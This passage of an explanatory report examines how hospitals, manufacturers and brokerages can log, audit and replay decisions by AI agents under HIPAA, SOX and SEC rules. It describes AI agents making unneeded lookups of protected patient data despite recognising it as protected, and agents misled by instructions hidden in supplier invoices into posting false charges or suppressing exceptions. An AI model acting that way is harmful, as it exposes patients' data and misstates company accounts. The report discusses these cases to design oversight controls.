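A check before each lookup did better. Under the strict policy, DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed 1,356 unneeded lookups and 3,832 necessary ones. When the same model judged each proposal separately, it let through 12 of the unneeded lookups and blocked 48 of the necessary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge let through no unneeded lookups and blocked 22 necessary ones. A simple rule based on the type of task was guaranteed to make no mistakes, because it used the same labels the researchers had used to define necessity. The two models also had that definition in their instructions. In a real hospital, someone would have to write the definition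 first.

### What a purpose would rest on

An access log seldom shows why someone opened a chart, so hospitals usually infer the reason from the employee's job. If a nurse works on the cardiology ward and the patient is being treated there, they assume the purpose was treatment. The Privacy Rule encourages this because it calls for limits by class of worker and doesn't require a reason for each opening. Lee and colleagues therefore describe a test of necessity for each lookup as stricter than the law, something a hospital may choose to impose on its agents.

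A login is reasonable evidence of why a record was opened when it belongs to a person with one job, but weak evidence when an agent uses it to prepare insurance forms, assign billing codes and summarise charts. Any of those tasks could explain the access, so the log would need a purpose field, and the reliability of that field would depend on who fills it in.

If the model fills in the purpose field, the field contains the model's stated reasoning. Lee and colleagues sorted the reasons models gave for unneeded lookups. Many cited the user's instructions or a plan to gather everything before answering. In 8 to 30 percent of cases, depending on the model, the model acknowledged that the tool would return protected data and used the tool anyway, although the two raters often disagreed about which cases fit this group. A model that accepts a false claim of approval would presumably also write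 "approved" in the purpose field.

If the nurse fills in the field, it records what she asked for, which is better evidence. This doesn't cover the overnight queue, which nobody requests patient by patient.

A work item is better evidence still. When a doctor orders a heart scan, the hospital's ordering system creates a request for the insurer's approval, with a number, before the agent starts. The harness can copy that number into each log entry without involving the model:

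```
2026-12-02T02:14:09.117Z requester=dept:insurance-approvals
  actor=agent:insurer-forms action=read patient=48213
  item=cardiology-note purpose=payment request=PA-5512
```

The privacy office can then run two checks that don't depend on human habits. The first compares the patients whose charts the agent opened with those who had an open request. If the agent opened 803 charts for 800 requests, the check flags the three extra patients, even on a busy night. The second compares each document's type with the hospital's list for that kind of request. For a heart scan, the list might include cardiology notes, recent test results and current medicines, so the check would flag a psychiatric note. This second check applies the Privacy Rule's categories to tasks instead of jobs, and it needs no language model.

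Neither check is complete. A cardiology note may mention the patient's depression, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their clean separation of data types fails in free text. A nurse could also create a false treatment request for her neighbour and let the agent read the chart. The agent's entries would look perfect, so to catch her, the hospital would have to notice that no doctor had ordered the treatment.

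The three extra charts also raise a legal problem. HIPAA's rules on notifying patients of breaches make an exception when a member of the workforce, or a person acting under the hospital's authority, opens a record by mistake, in good faith and within the scope of their authority, and the information goes no further. A nurse who opens the wrong Maria Garcia's chart is covered. The exception may not cover an agent, because an agent is not a person and it is hard to know what good faith would mean for one. The hospital may then have to carry out the rule's risk assessment each time and show a low probability that the data was compromised.

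### What HHS has left unfinished

In January 2025, HHS proposed the first major revision of the Security Rule in over a decade. Besides requiring identifiers for software, it would require hospitals to monitor activity in real time and alert staff to signs of unauthorised access. This wouldn't help much with agents if the alerts still relied on the volume of access, because they would only fire sooner.

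HHS originally aimed to finalise its overhaul of the HIPAA Security Rule in May 2026 but has pushed it back to July 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*, which reports nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal. HHS now lists the revision as a long-term action. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) cautions that the new date is only a planning estimate and that the existing rule applies in the meantime. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026), a coalition of more than 100 healthcare organisations campaigned against the proposal, while the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, the largest breach of health data in US history, added to the pressure for new rules. The EHR Association has urged HHS to publish a new proposal, and objects that parts of the current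 one would require hospitals to follow "authoritative sources" without naming any.

HHS has also not finished implementing an older requirement. The HITECH Act of 2009, which made vendors directly liable, requires a hospital's accounting of disclosures to include those made for treatment, payment and operations through an electronic health record. Patients could ask for the previous three years. In 2011 HHS proposed rules that went further and would have given patients an access report listing everyone who had opened their electronic record, including hospital staff. Hospitals objected to the cost and to naming their employees, and in 2018 HHS said it intended to withdraw the proposal. It appears not to have replaced it.

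The access report would have named the person who opened the record if that name was available, and otherwise the organisation. If a software agent had opened a patient's chart 40 times overnight, the patient would have seen 40 entries in the hospital's name. To be useful to patients, any new version would need a field that identifies software.

HHS has finished revising the Privacy Rule. GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the publication date as 19 November 2026 and the effective date as 19 January 2027. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) says hospitals have another 180 days to comply. They will have to give patients copies of their records within 15 days instead of 30, but this right covers the chart, not the access log. The revision also defines "electronic health record" to include imaging, laboratory and billing data. HITECH's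 accounting duty depends on that term, so a future accounting could cover billing agents as well as clinical ones.

According to the law firm Fenwick, the 2021 proposal for this revision included an exception from the minimum necessary standard for care coordination and case management. Even with such an exception, the standard would apply to the agent that prepares insurance forms, because the hospital sends those forms to get paid.

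HHS came closer to addressing agents in December 2025, when it proposed to clarify that "access" and "use" in its information-blocking rules include automated means such as autonomous AI systems. Those rules forbid vendors and healthcare providers from obstructing the sharing of health information without good reason. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reported in October that the final rule reduced the certification requirements for health software and postponed the proposals on information blocking. The clarification would have strengthened the case for letting agents access patient records, but it wouldn't have covered how hospitals should log or review what an agent read.

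## Whether a financial control worked

Each year, the management of a listed manufacturer must decide whether its system for catching wrong invoices worked as a whole, whereas a hospital's privacy office can judge each chart access on its own. If an agent matches the invoices, the answer depends on how the agent behaves across tens of thousands of them, most of which nobody looks at.

### What the statutes require of the manufacturer

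Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, which covers books and controls, lets management authorise transactions either specifically or in general terms. A policy of paying any invoice within 2 percent of its purchase order is a general authorisation, and anyone can check later whether a payment fell within it. The payables agent is also allowed to post an invoice with a larger difference if it finds a good explanation, and that authorisation is so loose that it is much harder to tell whether a payment fell within it.

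Suppose a supplier bills $10,400 for an order of $10,000, and the agent posts the full amount with the note "fuel surcharge agreed". If nobody at the company agreed to a surcharge, the ledger shows a $400 debt that the company doesn't owe and a false reason for it. One such entry would hardly breach the statute, since prudent officials tolerate some errors, but the controls have to keep such entries from accumulating.

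Under section 302 of SOX, the chief executive and the finance chief certify that, as far as they know, a report contains no untrue statement of a material fact. They also report significant changes to internal controls. Replacing a dozen payables clerks with an agent may well be such a change. It is less clear whether a vendor replacing the agent's language model counts as one, and the officers may never hear of it. Corporate Compliance Insights distinguishes AI that supports a decision a person still makes from AI whose output becomes part of the record the officer attests to. The payables agent's postings become part of that record.

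Management's section 404 assessment and the auditor's opinion both describe the controls as of the end of the financial year. Under the PCAOB's auditing standard *AS 2201*, controls with even one material weakness aren't effective. A material weakness is a flaw, or a combination of flaws, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company won't prevent or catch a material misstatement in time. A misstatement is material, roughly, if it is large enough to matter to a reasonable investor.

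A company can fail this test with correct accounts, because the severity of a flaw depends on the errors it could allow. In testimony to a House committee, Cunningham (2025) criticised SOX partly because weak controls can coexist with correct accounts, and strong controls with misstated ones. For the payables agent, a year without a known error doesn't prove that the control worked, so the auditor has to test the control directly.

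### Manual and automated controls

Payables departments usually combine several kinds of control:

| Kind of control | Example | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A supervisor reads each invoice above $50,000 and signs it | The supervisor is careless or absent |
| Automated | The accounting system blocks an invoice priced more than 2 percent above the order | Someone enters the wrong percentage |
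| Manual, relying on a system | A controller reviews a monthly report of deliveries without invoices | The report leaves some deliveries out |
| General IT control | A manager approves every change to the accounting program | Someone changes the program without approval |

General IT controls protect the programs that check invoices by governing who can change them, who can use them and how the computers run. If anyone could edit the 2 percent rule, a successful test of the rule in March would prove little about whether it worked in June.

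The payables agent fits none of these kinds well. It reads documents and weighs explanations like a clerk, but the company installs it like a program. Under PCAOB standards, the auditor of any control asks whether the "person performing the control" has the necessary authority and competence, and an agent isn't a person. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry lower risk if the general IT controls are effective, so if the manufacturer labels its agent an automated control, the auditor may start from a lower estimate of risk and test it less. But the same list of risk factors includes the significance of the judgments that a control involves. Accepting an explanation for a price difference is a judgment, so the label shouldn't decide how much the auditor tests.

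How the company uses the output matters more. COSO, a committee sponsored by five accounting and auditing bodies, publishes the framework that companies most commonly use to assess their controls. Under COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), a company relies on AI when the AI's output is part of the evidence that a control works. If an AI matches entries to documents and a manager approves the entries based only on the AI's output, the company relies on the AI. If an employee repeats the match for all or a sample of the entries and records the review, the company doesn't rely on it. The manufacturer posts most invoices without anyone repeating the match, so it relies on the agent.

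### Why one test can be enough for a program

Auditors often test an automated control on a single transaction of each kind, although AS 2201 doesn't prescribe a number. Its Appendix B lets them do even less testing in later years through a method called benchmarking. The PCAOB's reasoning follows, with an unstated second step filled in.

1. Entirely automated controls are "generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure".
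2. Such a control therefore treats all transactions of the same kind alike.
3. It stays as it was when the auditor last tested it, provided that the general IT controls work and the auditor verifies that nobody has changed it.
4. So the auditor may conclude that it still works without repeating last year's tests.

The consulting firm Protiviti (2022) considers three years a generally appropriate interval before auditors retest, but notes that high-risk areas such as revenue typically don't qualify. The reasoning is sound for the 2 percent rule, because an auditor who sees the system accept an invoice 1.9 percent over the order and block one 2.1 percent over has learned nearly everything about the rule.

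An agent doesn't get tired or forget, but it can misread a delivery note, accept a false explanation, or follow an instruction that a supplier has hidden in an invoice. These failures can put the same wrong entries in the ledger as a tired or forgetful person can.

The second step fails because a language model samples its output, so the agent may post an invoice on one run and hold it on another. It would still fail if the manufacturer froze the model and got the same output from the same input every time. A test on one invoice would then show what happens to that invoice, but not to the next one, whose covering letter is worded differently. One test is enough for the 2 percent rule because the rule is written down and its boundary is known, whereas nobody can look up which explanations the agent will accept.

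The third step fails whenever the vendor updates the model. The PCAOB advises auditors to consider whether they can match the control to a defined program, whether that program is stable, and whether a reliable report shows when its code was last compiled. When a vendor hosts the model, the company may have no such report. AS 2201 also warns that an automated control may depend on other files, as an interest calculation depends on a correct rate table. The agent depends in the same way on everything it reads, including its instructions and the supplier's letters.

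The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when the possibility of changes is remote, for example because the vendor doesn't let customers modify the source code. Customers can't modify a hosted model either, but the vendor can replace it, so that restriction doesn't by itself make changes unlikely.

A company can repair much of the third step by contracting for a fixed model version, locking the instructions and logging every change, but the problem with the second step remains. An auditor can benchmark the ordinary code around the agent like any other program, so the manufacturer could let code compare the three documents and send the agent only the invoices that don't match. If 85 percent of 50,000 invoices a year matched, the agent's judgment would affect 7,500.

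### How many invoices to test

The auditor can't rely on one test, so they have to decide how many are enough. For each invoice in the sample, the auditor could repeat the match from the original documents and count an error whenever the agent's posting was wrong. Of the kinds of test the PCAOB lists, this re-performance ordinarily gives the strongest evidence.

If the agent errs on each invoice with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* tests find no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean tests, the highest error rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one at which a clean result would have had only a 5 percent chance:

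p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 25 tests, a common sample for a control that operates every day, p_max is about 11 percent. This doesn't mean that the agent is wrong on 11 percent of invoices, only that the sample can't rule it out. To bring the limit down to 1 percent takes 299 clean tests. The table gives the chance that an agent with a given error rate passes without a single error:

| True error rate | 25 tests | 60 tests | 299 tests |
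|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 98 percent | 94 percent | 74 percent |
| 1 percent | 78 percent | 55 percent | 5 percent |
| 5 percent | 28 percent | 5 percent | Almost none |

Requiring zero errors is also strict. An agent that errs on 0.5 percent of invoices, half the 1 percent limit, would complete 299 tests without an error only 22 percent of the time. If the auditor accepts one error, showing that the error rate is within the same limit takes 473 tests.

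A clerk who is wrong 1 percent of the time passes 25 tests 78 percent of the time, the same as a software agent with that error rate. Auditors have been able to accept such samples from people for years because the sample is never the only evidence. The PCAOB requires auditors to test the balances of significant accounts directly, whatever they conclude about the controls, and a control can be effective despite some deviations. Auditors can also consider a clerk's training and experience.

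The objection is a good reason not to demand 299 tests in every case, but the comparison with clerks has limits. A dozen clerks make different mistakes, and one of them may notice another's. A single agent that misunderstands partial deliveries may make the same mistake on every invoice that involves one. Updating the agent's model is also like replacing all the clerks at once.

The size of the errors matters as much as their number. Suppose the 50,000 invoices average $4,000, or $200 million in all. If the agent got 1 percent of them wrong by $400 each, like the surcharge, the 500 errors would put the accounts off by $200,000, which a company of that size might well consider immaterial. Five large invoices posted in the wrong year could distort the accounts more than all 500, so an auditor would do better to test the largest invoices separately.

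### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula assumes that each test is an independent draw from the same process. An auditor who picks 299 invoices at random from the whole year comes close to meeting this assumption. The limit then holds for that year's postings even if the errors come in clusters, because the chance of picking an invoice from a cluster is proportional to the cluster's size.

Other ways of choosing the sample give weaker evidence. If the auditor tests ten invoices from each of 30 suppliers, and the agent treats all invoices from one supplier alike, the 300 tests may give little more evidence than 30 independent tests. The limit is then about 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent. Running the agent 299 times on one invoice shows only how consistently it handles that invoice.

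A model update violates the other half of the assumption, that the process stays the same. Suppose the vendor replaces a model that made no errors with one that errs on 5 percent of invoices, starting on 1 September. A sample of 25 invoices spread evenly over the year includes about eight from the new version, and the chance that all eight are correct is 66 percent. The auditor would probably find no errors, although the control had deteriorated and the new version was operating at year-end.

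When auditors test a control before year-end, they have to decide what further evidence they need for the remaining months. The PCAOB lists significant changes since the test among the factors to consider. If the risk is low, asking the company may be enough. After a model update, asking seems inadequate, because the company may know no more about the new version than the auditor does.

The cautious course is to treat each new version as a new control. With four versions a year and 299 tests of each, the auditor would have to check 1,196 invoices. At half an hour each, that would take about 600 hours. Zanin reports in *5 Questions to Ask Before Your SOX Team Adopts AI Agents* that companies in a 2025 KPMG survey spent an average of more than 15,000 hours a year on their SOX programmes, about 40 percent of it on testing. Testing this one control would therefore take up about a tenth of an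 average company's testing time.

One cheaper way is for the manufacturer to keep a set of past invoices with known correct answers and run every new version of the agent on it before switching over. This tests the agent only on past problems, so the manufacturer would still need to check some current invoices. It would also have to store the answers where the agent can't access them.

### An agent that proposes, justifies and posts

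Testing measures how often the agent is wrong, and segregation of duties limits the damage when it is. Under this rule, no one actor may both start and approve the same transaction. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Uniqus Consultech, lists four duties that one person shouldn't combine: initiating a transaction, authorising it, recording it, and having custody of the assets. An agent that coordinates a whole process can hold all four unless the system's design prevents it.

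The manufacturer's agent proposes that an invoice is payable, writes the justification and posts the entry. Because the company pays posted invoices on their due date, posting in effect releases the money.

Suppose the supplier who charged the $400 encloses a letter saying that the manufacturer's buyer agreed to the surcharge by phone. A human clerk might pass the invoice to a supervisor, who would call the buyer. The agent reads the letter, writes "surcharge agreed by phone with buyer" and posts the invoice. An employee who later reads that note learns only what the supplier claimed. Uniqus Consultech calls this the self-review problem, in which an agent that prepares a reconciliation and also drafts the review memo is producing evidence about its own work.

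The manufacturer could divide the work in several ways:

| Arrangement | What it separates | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one login | Nothing | Any letter that persuades the agent |
| Two agents with separate logins and the same model | System permissions | A letter that persuades the same model twice |
| An agent proposes, and a person approves from its explanation | Formal authority | Any error with a plausible explanation |
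| An agent proposes, code checks the amounts, and a person checks disputed items with the buyer | Permissions, authority and sources of evidence | A false letter that the buyer confirms |

Two agents with separate logins would satisfy a reviewer who looks only at permissions. Separation of duties works between people partly because two people seldom make the same mistake or share the same dishonest purpose, but two copies of one model may well make the same mistake. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers this problem using a case where an agent matches invoices and a supplier's note contains a hidden instruction to suppress an exception.

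If internal audit checks the matching with a second agent on the same model, whatever deceived the first agent may deceive the second. The two checks are more likely to fail independently if an outside firm uses another vendor's model. In a hypothetical example where each model misses the instruction 10 percent of the time, both would miss it 1 percent of the time if their misses were independent. Models trained on similar text may miss the same instructions, however, so the true figure would probably lie between 1 and 10 percent. A rule engine does better on a simpler fraud, the duplicate invoice with altered payee details, which it catches every time.

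Approval by a person fails in a different way. Uniqus Consultech argues that if the approval is only a quick check, the agent has in effect made the judgment. With 7,500 mismatched invoices a year, or 30 each working day, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each needs five hours a day. If the company budgets half an hour a day, the reviewer has one minute per invoice, which is only enough for a quick check.

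Permissions still matter, especially for the vendor master, the file that holds suppliers' names and bank details. A fraudster who gets one account number changed can collect every later payment to that supplier. Uniqus Consultech therefore recommends that the login used to process invoices have no permission to change the vendor master, and that payments require independent approval that the agent cannot give or alter.

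Checking each login separately can miss a breach of segregation of duties that spans several agents and systems. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* asks companies whether they would detect such a breach. For example, one agent may create purchase orders, another record deliveries and a third post invoices. Each login looks proper in its own system, but a coordinating agent that instructs all three can order goods that never existed, record their delivery and pay for them.

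Excess permissions can lead to adverse audit findings even if no one has attacked the system. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioner's account of agents in regulated finance, describes access reviews that found service accounts with permissions that no role justified, because the company's system of roles assumed human employees with defined jobs.

The PCAOB accepts that smaller companies with few accounting staff may use alternative controls instead of segregating duties, and the auditor then evaluates those controls. The manufacturer could have an employee compare its ledger with suppliers' statements every month and approve each payment run. To offset a serious flaw, such a control has to be precise enough to catch a misstatement that could be material. An employee who approves a single total for 900 payments wouldn't notice the surcharge, and probably wouldn't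 notice a false invoice for $60,000.

### COSO's guidance and the companies' own framework

COSO published its guidance on generative AI on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The guidance applies COSO's 2013 framework to AI and isn't binding. Under the guidance, a company should treat generative AI's output as claims to validate, because the technology is "probabilistic, not deterministic". A company that relies on AI for a control should document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked.

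COSO lists five ways to test such a control:

- people review the output, from a sample of exceptions up to a complete repeat of the work
- the company runs the AI on test cases, including unusual ones
- the company compares the output with that of other models or of deterministic programs
- software watches the output for anomalies and gradual change
- an outside party reviews the model or its output

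The first four also appear in a framework from Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of finance chiefs and controllers. FEI Daily's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* explains that the framework tests outcomes rather than trying to audit the inner workings of an AI system. FEI is one of COSO's five sponsors, so the agreement between the two is weaker support than agreement between independent groups would be.

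Testing outcomes is still sensible, because auditors have never directly observed how clerks think. It works best when there is a correct answer, such as whether an invoice is a duplicate. When the outcome is a judgment, such as how much to set aside for a disputed bill, the tester can only compare it with another judgment, so the error rate measures how often the judgments differ.

In a COSO example that resembles the payables agent, an agent that reconciles accounts may post an entry by itself only if its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Every other entry goes to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the company samples the postings afterwards. The control depends mostly on validating the threshold. A model can be wrong even when its confidence is high, so the company has to measure how often entries above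 the threshold are in error, which takes the same hundreds of tests.

In another case, which COSO calls "The Vanishing Accrual", a company used generative AI to record expected expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the model left the expense out of the accounts. A month-end comparison of actual and expected figures caught the omission because it didn't depend on the model, but closing the books took longer and the next month needed an adjustment. Nobody had changed the model. A conventional program could have failed in the same way, and the PCAOB warns that an automated control may stop working when the business changes.

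COSO also suggests that companies may have to redefine "control failure" by setting acceptable ranges for accuracy and other measures instead of a single pass or fail. This has precedent, since auditors already accept some deviations. But management might choose a range that its agent already meets. A company could guard against this by setting the limit before it sees any test results, based on how much misstatement it could tolerate.

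Deloitte adds that companies need to keep monitoring such a system after they set it up, and recommends tracking figures such as the volume of transactions and the share that people override. If the override rate falls from 6 percent to 1 percent, the agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking its work.

### Can the chief executive still certify?

Alex Li argues that agents create six structural gaps in SOX compliance, because sections 302 and 404 assume that people design, operate and monitor controls, that a company can identify who operates them, and that auditors can reconstruct the evidence. Li's central claim is that a chief executive's assurance may mean less when important reporting processes depend on logic that is opaque, non-deterministic or impossible to reconstruct. In an earlier version, Li argued that the certification does become weaker, because the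 executive can't meaningfully evaluate such processes.

Chief executives already certify the work of thousands of employees whose reasoning they can't inspect, and most can't read the code of their accounting system either. Reasonable assurance comes from evidence that the controls worked, which a company can gather for a software agent by testing enough of its postings. The agent's opacity matters more when a test finds an error. A clerk can explain a mistake, so the controller can look for others like it. With an agent, the company has the stored trace and an explanation that may not give the real cause, so it may not know which other invoices to check.

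### What the PCAOB has done so far

The PCAOB has updated its rules on electronic evidence but not its reasoning about automated controls. Amendments published in the Federal Register (2024) apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. They specify how auditors should evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outside and passes on as evidence, and they emphasise controls over information technology. An emailed invoice is information of this kind, so an auditor testing the payables agent has to consider whether the invoices themselves are genuine. Changes to AS 2201 that take effect on 15 December 2026 amend one paragraph on planning and add another at the end, but leave the paragraphs on benchmarking unchanged.

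The board got new leadership in February 2026 and has been collecting views on its priorities. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported in May that dozens of comment letters put AI near the top of the list. The firm Grant Thornton asked for principle-based guidance on auditors' own use of AI, which is a separate question from how to audit a client's agent. *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026) reported in September that the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, expects AI to make accounting stronger.

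An agenda described in PCAOB's *A Forward Look* lists targeted changes to the standard on audit firms' quality control, a permanent inspection programme for the auditors of broker-dealers, and continued research on data and technology. That research may lead to a new standard, but auditors can't yet use it to decide how many of the agent's invoices to test. In *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*, Hagy (2026) reported on 1 October that the board had revised its agendas after its first public consultation on them.

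## Whether a decision can be repeated or reconstructed

An auditor who finds a wrong posting by a payables agent will want to know what led the agent to make it. If a payroll program had made the error, the auditor could run the same input again and get the same wrong answer. The agent may post the invoice correctly on the second run, and the auditor would then learn almost nothing about the first.

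People use the word "reproduce" for three different things. For the purchase of 1,000 shares, they are:

- re-creating a document, which means producing the order memorandum exactly as it stood on the day of the trade
- repeating the decision, which means giving the agent the same information and getting the same order
- reconstructing the decision, which means establishing from stored records alone what the agent knew, what it decided, who permitted it and what happened next

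A firm can keep a record of a decision without being able to explain or repeat it. For example, it may have a complete copy of the order memorandum but not know why the agent bought the shares. It may also be able to explain a purchase in detail even though the agent would not make the same purchase if it were run again.

### What the rules require

Under Rule 17a-4, a broker-dealer can keep its electronic records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase. Since 2023 it can instead use a system that, in the SEC's words, permits "the recreation of an original record if it is modified or deleted". If an employee changes a recorded order from 1,000 shares to 1,100, the firm must still be able to produce the original version. FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022), a chart of the changes, adds that the system must automatically verify the completeness and accuracy of its recording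 process. These duties concern the record itself, so a firm can meet them as easily for an agent's order as for a broker's.

The rule lets firms rerun reports on unusual account activity instead of keeping them, which is the closest it comes to relying on repetition, but it also allows for the possibility that a rerun will fail.

The HIPAA Security Rule requires only limited reconstruction, because a hospital must record and examine activity in its systems but not the reasons for it. The accounting rules require enough detail to trace a transaction and its authorisation. An auditor who re-performs a control matches the original documents again without needing the agent. Auditors assume repeatability only when they test one instance of an automated control and rely on it for the rest.

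A firm therefore doesn't break any of these rules just because its agent can't repeat a decision. But the less reliably the agent can repeat its decisions, the more the firm depends on the records it stored at the time.

### Why the same decision may not come back

Sampling, the random choice of each token, is the best-known reason an agent may not repeat a decision, and a firm can't always turn it off. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, don't let customers set the temperature that controls this randomness.

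Results can vary on shared servers even without sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the variation to server load, which changes how many requests the server processes together and therefore the order in which it adds rounded numbers. In an extreme case, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Another common explanation is that a graphics processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but when the company's engineers ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, they got identical results every time. The vendor could in principle repeat a run by sending the same group of requests again, but the brokerage can't, because its own records wouldn't show who else was using the server.

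Caching adds more variation. To save work, a server may keep its calculations for the opening of a text and reuse them when it receives the same opening. This happens constantly with agents, because the harness resends the whole text at each step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested requests one at a time so that no other request could interfere. With the cache off, the outputs repeated exactly, but processing the same request with and without the cache could produce different outputs.

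Engineers can remove the effect of load by fixing the order of addition, and SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, offers this as an option, but it slows the server. *CoRun* (2026) reports throughput losses of up to 74 percent, and *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may explain why deterministic computation is largely confined to debugging and verification. Both papers propose faster methods, so the slowdown may shrink. For now, a brokerage that wants exact repetition would probably have to run the model on its own machines and accept slower service.

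Fixed arithmetic doesn't help if the vendor replaces the model. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work that compares a service's outputs to detect whether the provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version. A firm could check for this by sending the same test prompts every morning, although a single changed answer would be weak evidence because outputs ordinarily vary. Vendors also retire old versions, so the model behind a trade may no longer be available when an examiner asks about the trade three years later.

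The data also changes. By the time anyone reruns the purchase, the price has moved and the web page may have a new headline.

### Frozen replays and live reruns

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), an IBM study, defines a replay as repeating an execution under a stated configuration, then comparing it with the stored records. The configuration includes the input, model, instructions, tools and environment (the data and systems the tools reach).

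In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again and gets current results. If it bought the first time and now declines to, the cause could be the agent or the new price. In a replay with a frozen environment, the harness returns the stored results, so the agent sees the same price and headline it saw on the day of the trade. An examiner who asks about a past trade needs the frozen replay, because a live rerun shows only what the agent would do now.

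A frozen replay takes more preparation than saving a list of answers. The agent may request data it didn't request the first time, such as a second company's price, and the store won't contain it. The firm has to decide beforehand whether the replay then stops, returns an error, or fetches live data and marks the result. The firm also has to simulate every tool that changes something, or the replay could buy another 1,000 shares. If a run changes the simulated account, the firm must reset it before the next run.

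The result also depends on what the reviewer compares. For the brokerage agent, the levels of comparison are:

| Level | A difference it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Decision | One run buys and another waits |
| Set of tools | One run checks the customer's holdings and another doesn't |
| Order of tools, with repeats | One run reads the news before it checks the price, and another does the reverse |
| Arguments, the details sent to each tool | One run asks for 1,000 shares and another for 1,100 |
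| Results | The same price request returns $48 in one run and $49 in another |

Two runs of an agent can use the same tools in the same order, make identical lookups, and still reach different decisions.

### What the replay tests found

Khatchadourian compared decisions, sets of tools and orders of tools in 2,957 stored runs on two invented tasks with 50 cases each. In compliance triage, the agent looked into an alert about a transaction and chose to escalate, dismiss or investigate it. In data operations, it dealt with a faulty record and chose to repair, escalate or quarantine it. Nearly all the models dated from 2025. The table gives selected results, as the percentage of cases in which every run agreed:

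| Model and task | Cases | Runs per case | Decision | Set of tools | Order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, compliance | 50 | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance | 50 | 8 | 86 | 100 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, compliance | 44 | 3 | 68 | 59 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance | 50 | 3 | 82 | 100 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, data operations | 50 | 3 | 84 | 56 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4, data operations | 25 | 3 | 64 | 36 | 20 |

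Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision in 84 percent of the data operations cases but called its tools in the same order in only 26 percent. In one case, all three runs quarantined a record with a negative trade price, but only one called the tool that refers a problem to a person. GPT-OSS, by contrast, called its tools in the same order in three compliance cases while its decision changed between runs.

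The number of runs affects these scores. Suppose an agent gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, independently on each run. The chance that *k* runs all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

which is 73 percent for three runs and 43 percent for eight. GPT-OSS's 86 percent over eight runs is therefore a stronger result than Claude Sonnet 4's 82 percent over three, by more than the four points suggest. A firm that reported its agent's repeatability without the number of runs could improve the figure by testing less.

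The study's own logs have two flaws that firms' records should avoid. When the program couldn't find a decision in the model's reply, it filled in a default, "investigate" or "quarantine", and the logs don't distinguish these defaults from the model's decisions. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the program rather than the model. The logs also record a temperature of zero for the Claude models, although the requests didn't set one. A firm's log should contain the settings the program actually sent, because an auditor who relied on the intended settings would replay the agent under the wrong conditions.

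*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports a rerun of the two tasks with newer models on 23 July 2026, this time with arguments and results stored. Each model ran every case three times, and 570 of the 600 runs were usable. The score is the share of runs that match the most common outcome for the case, so with three runs it can't fall below 33 percent.

| Model | Decision | Order of tools | Order, arguments and results |
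|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95 percent | 69 percent | 52 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 percent | 67 percent | 45 percent |

In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and escalated the problem in all three runs. In one run, it worded its search for earlier fixes differently and found nothing, so it made the decision with less evidence. In the other two, it found an entry about 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation.

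Some of this variation is harmless. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested six older models on 19 office tasks, with 1,140 runs in all. The arguments passed to tools varied more than the order of the tools, but failure was predicted by variation in the choice and order of tools, not in the arguments. Where a model used tools in a steady order on a task, it got 90 percent of runs right, compared with 61 percent elsewhere. Much of the variation in arguments was in search phrases, date formats and the wording of messages. For a trade, the arguments include the account and the number of shares, so a reviewer has to decide beforehand which arguments must match exactly.

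Vague requests also reduced consistency. The arguments overlapped by 52 percent on tasks the researcher deliberately left unclear, compared with 72 percent on the others. A firm can probably make its agent more repeatable by writing clearer instructions, whichever model it uses.

Better models have improved consistency less than one might expect. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, running each task five times. Accuracy rose over that period, but agents that could solve a task still often failed to solve it every time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways. The two benchmarks covered general research tasks and customer service, so the results may not apply to a narrow task such as matching invoices.

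### What agreement leaves out

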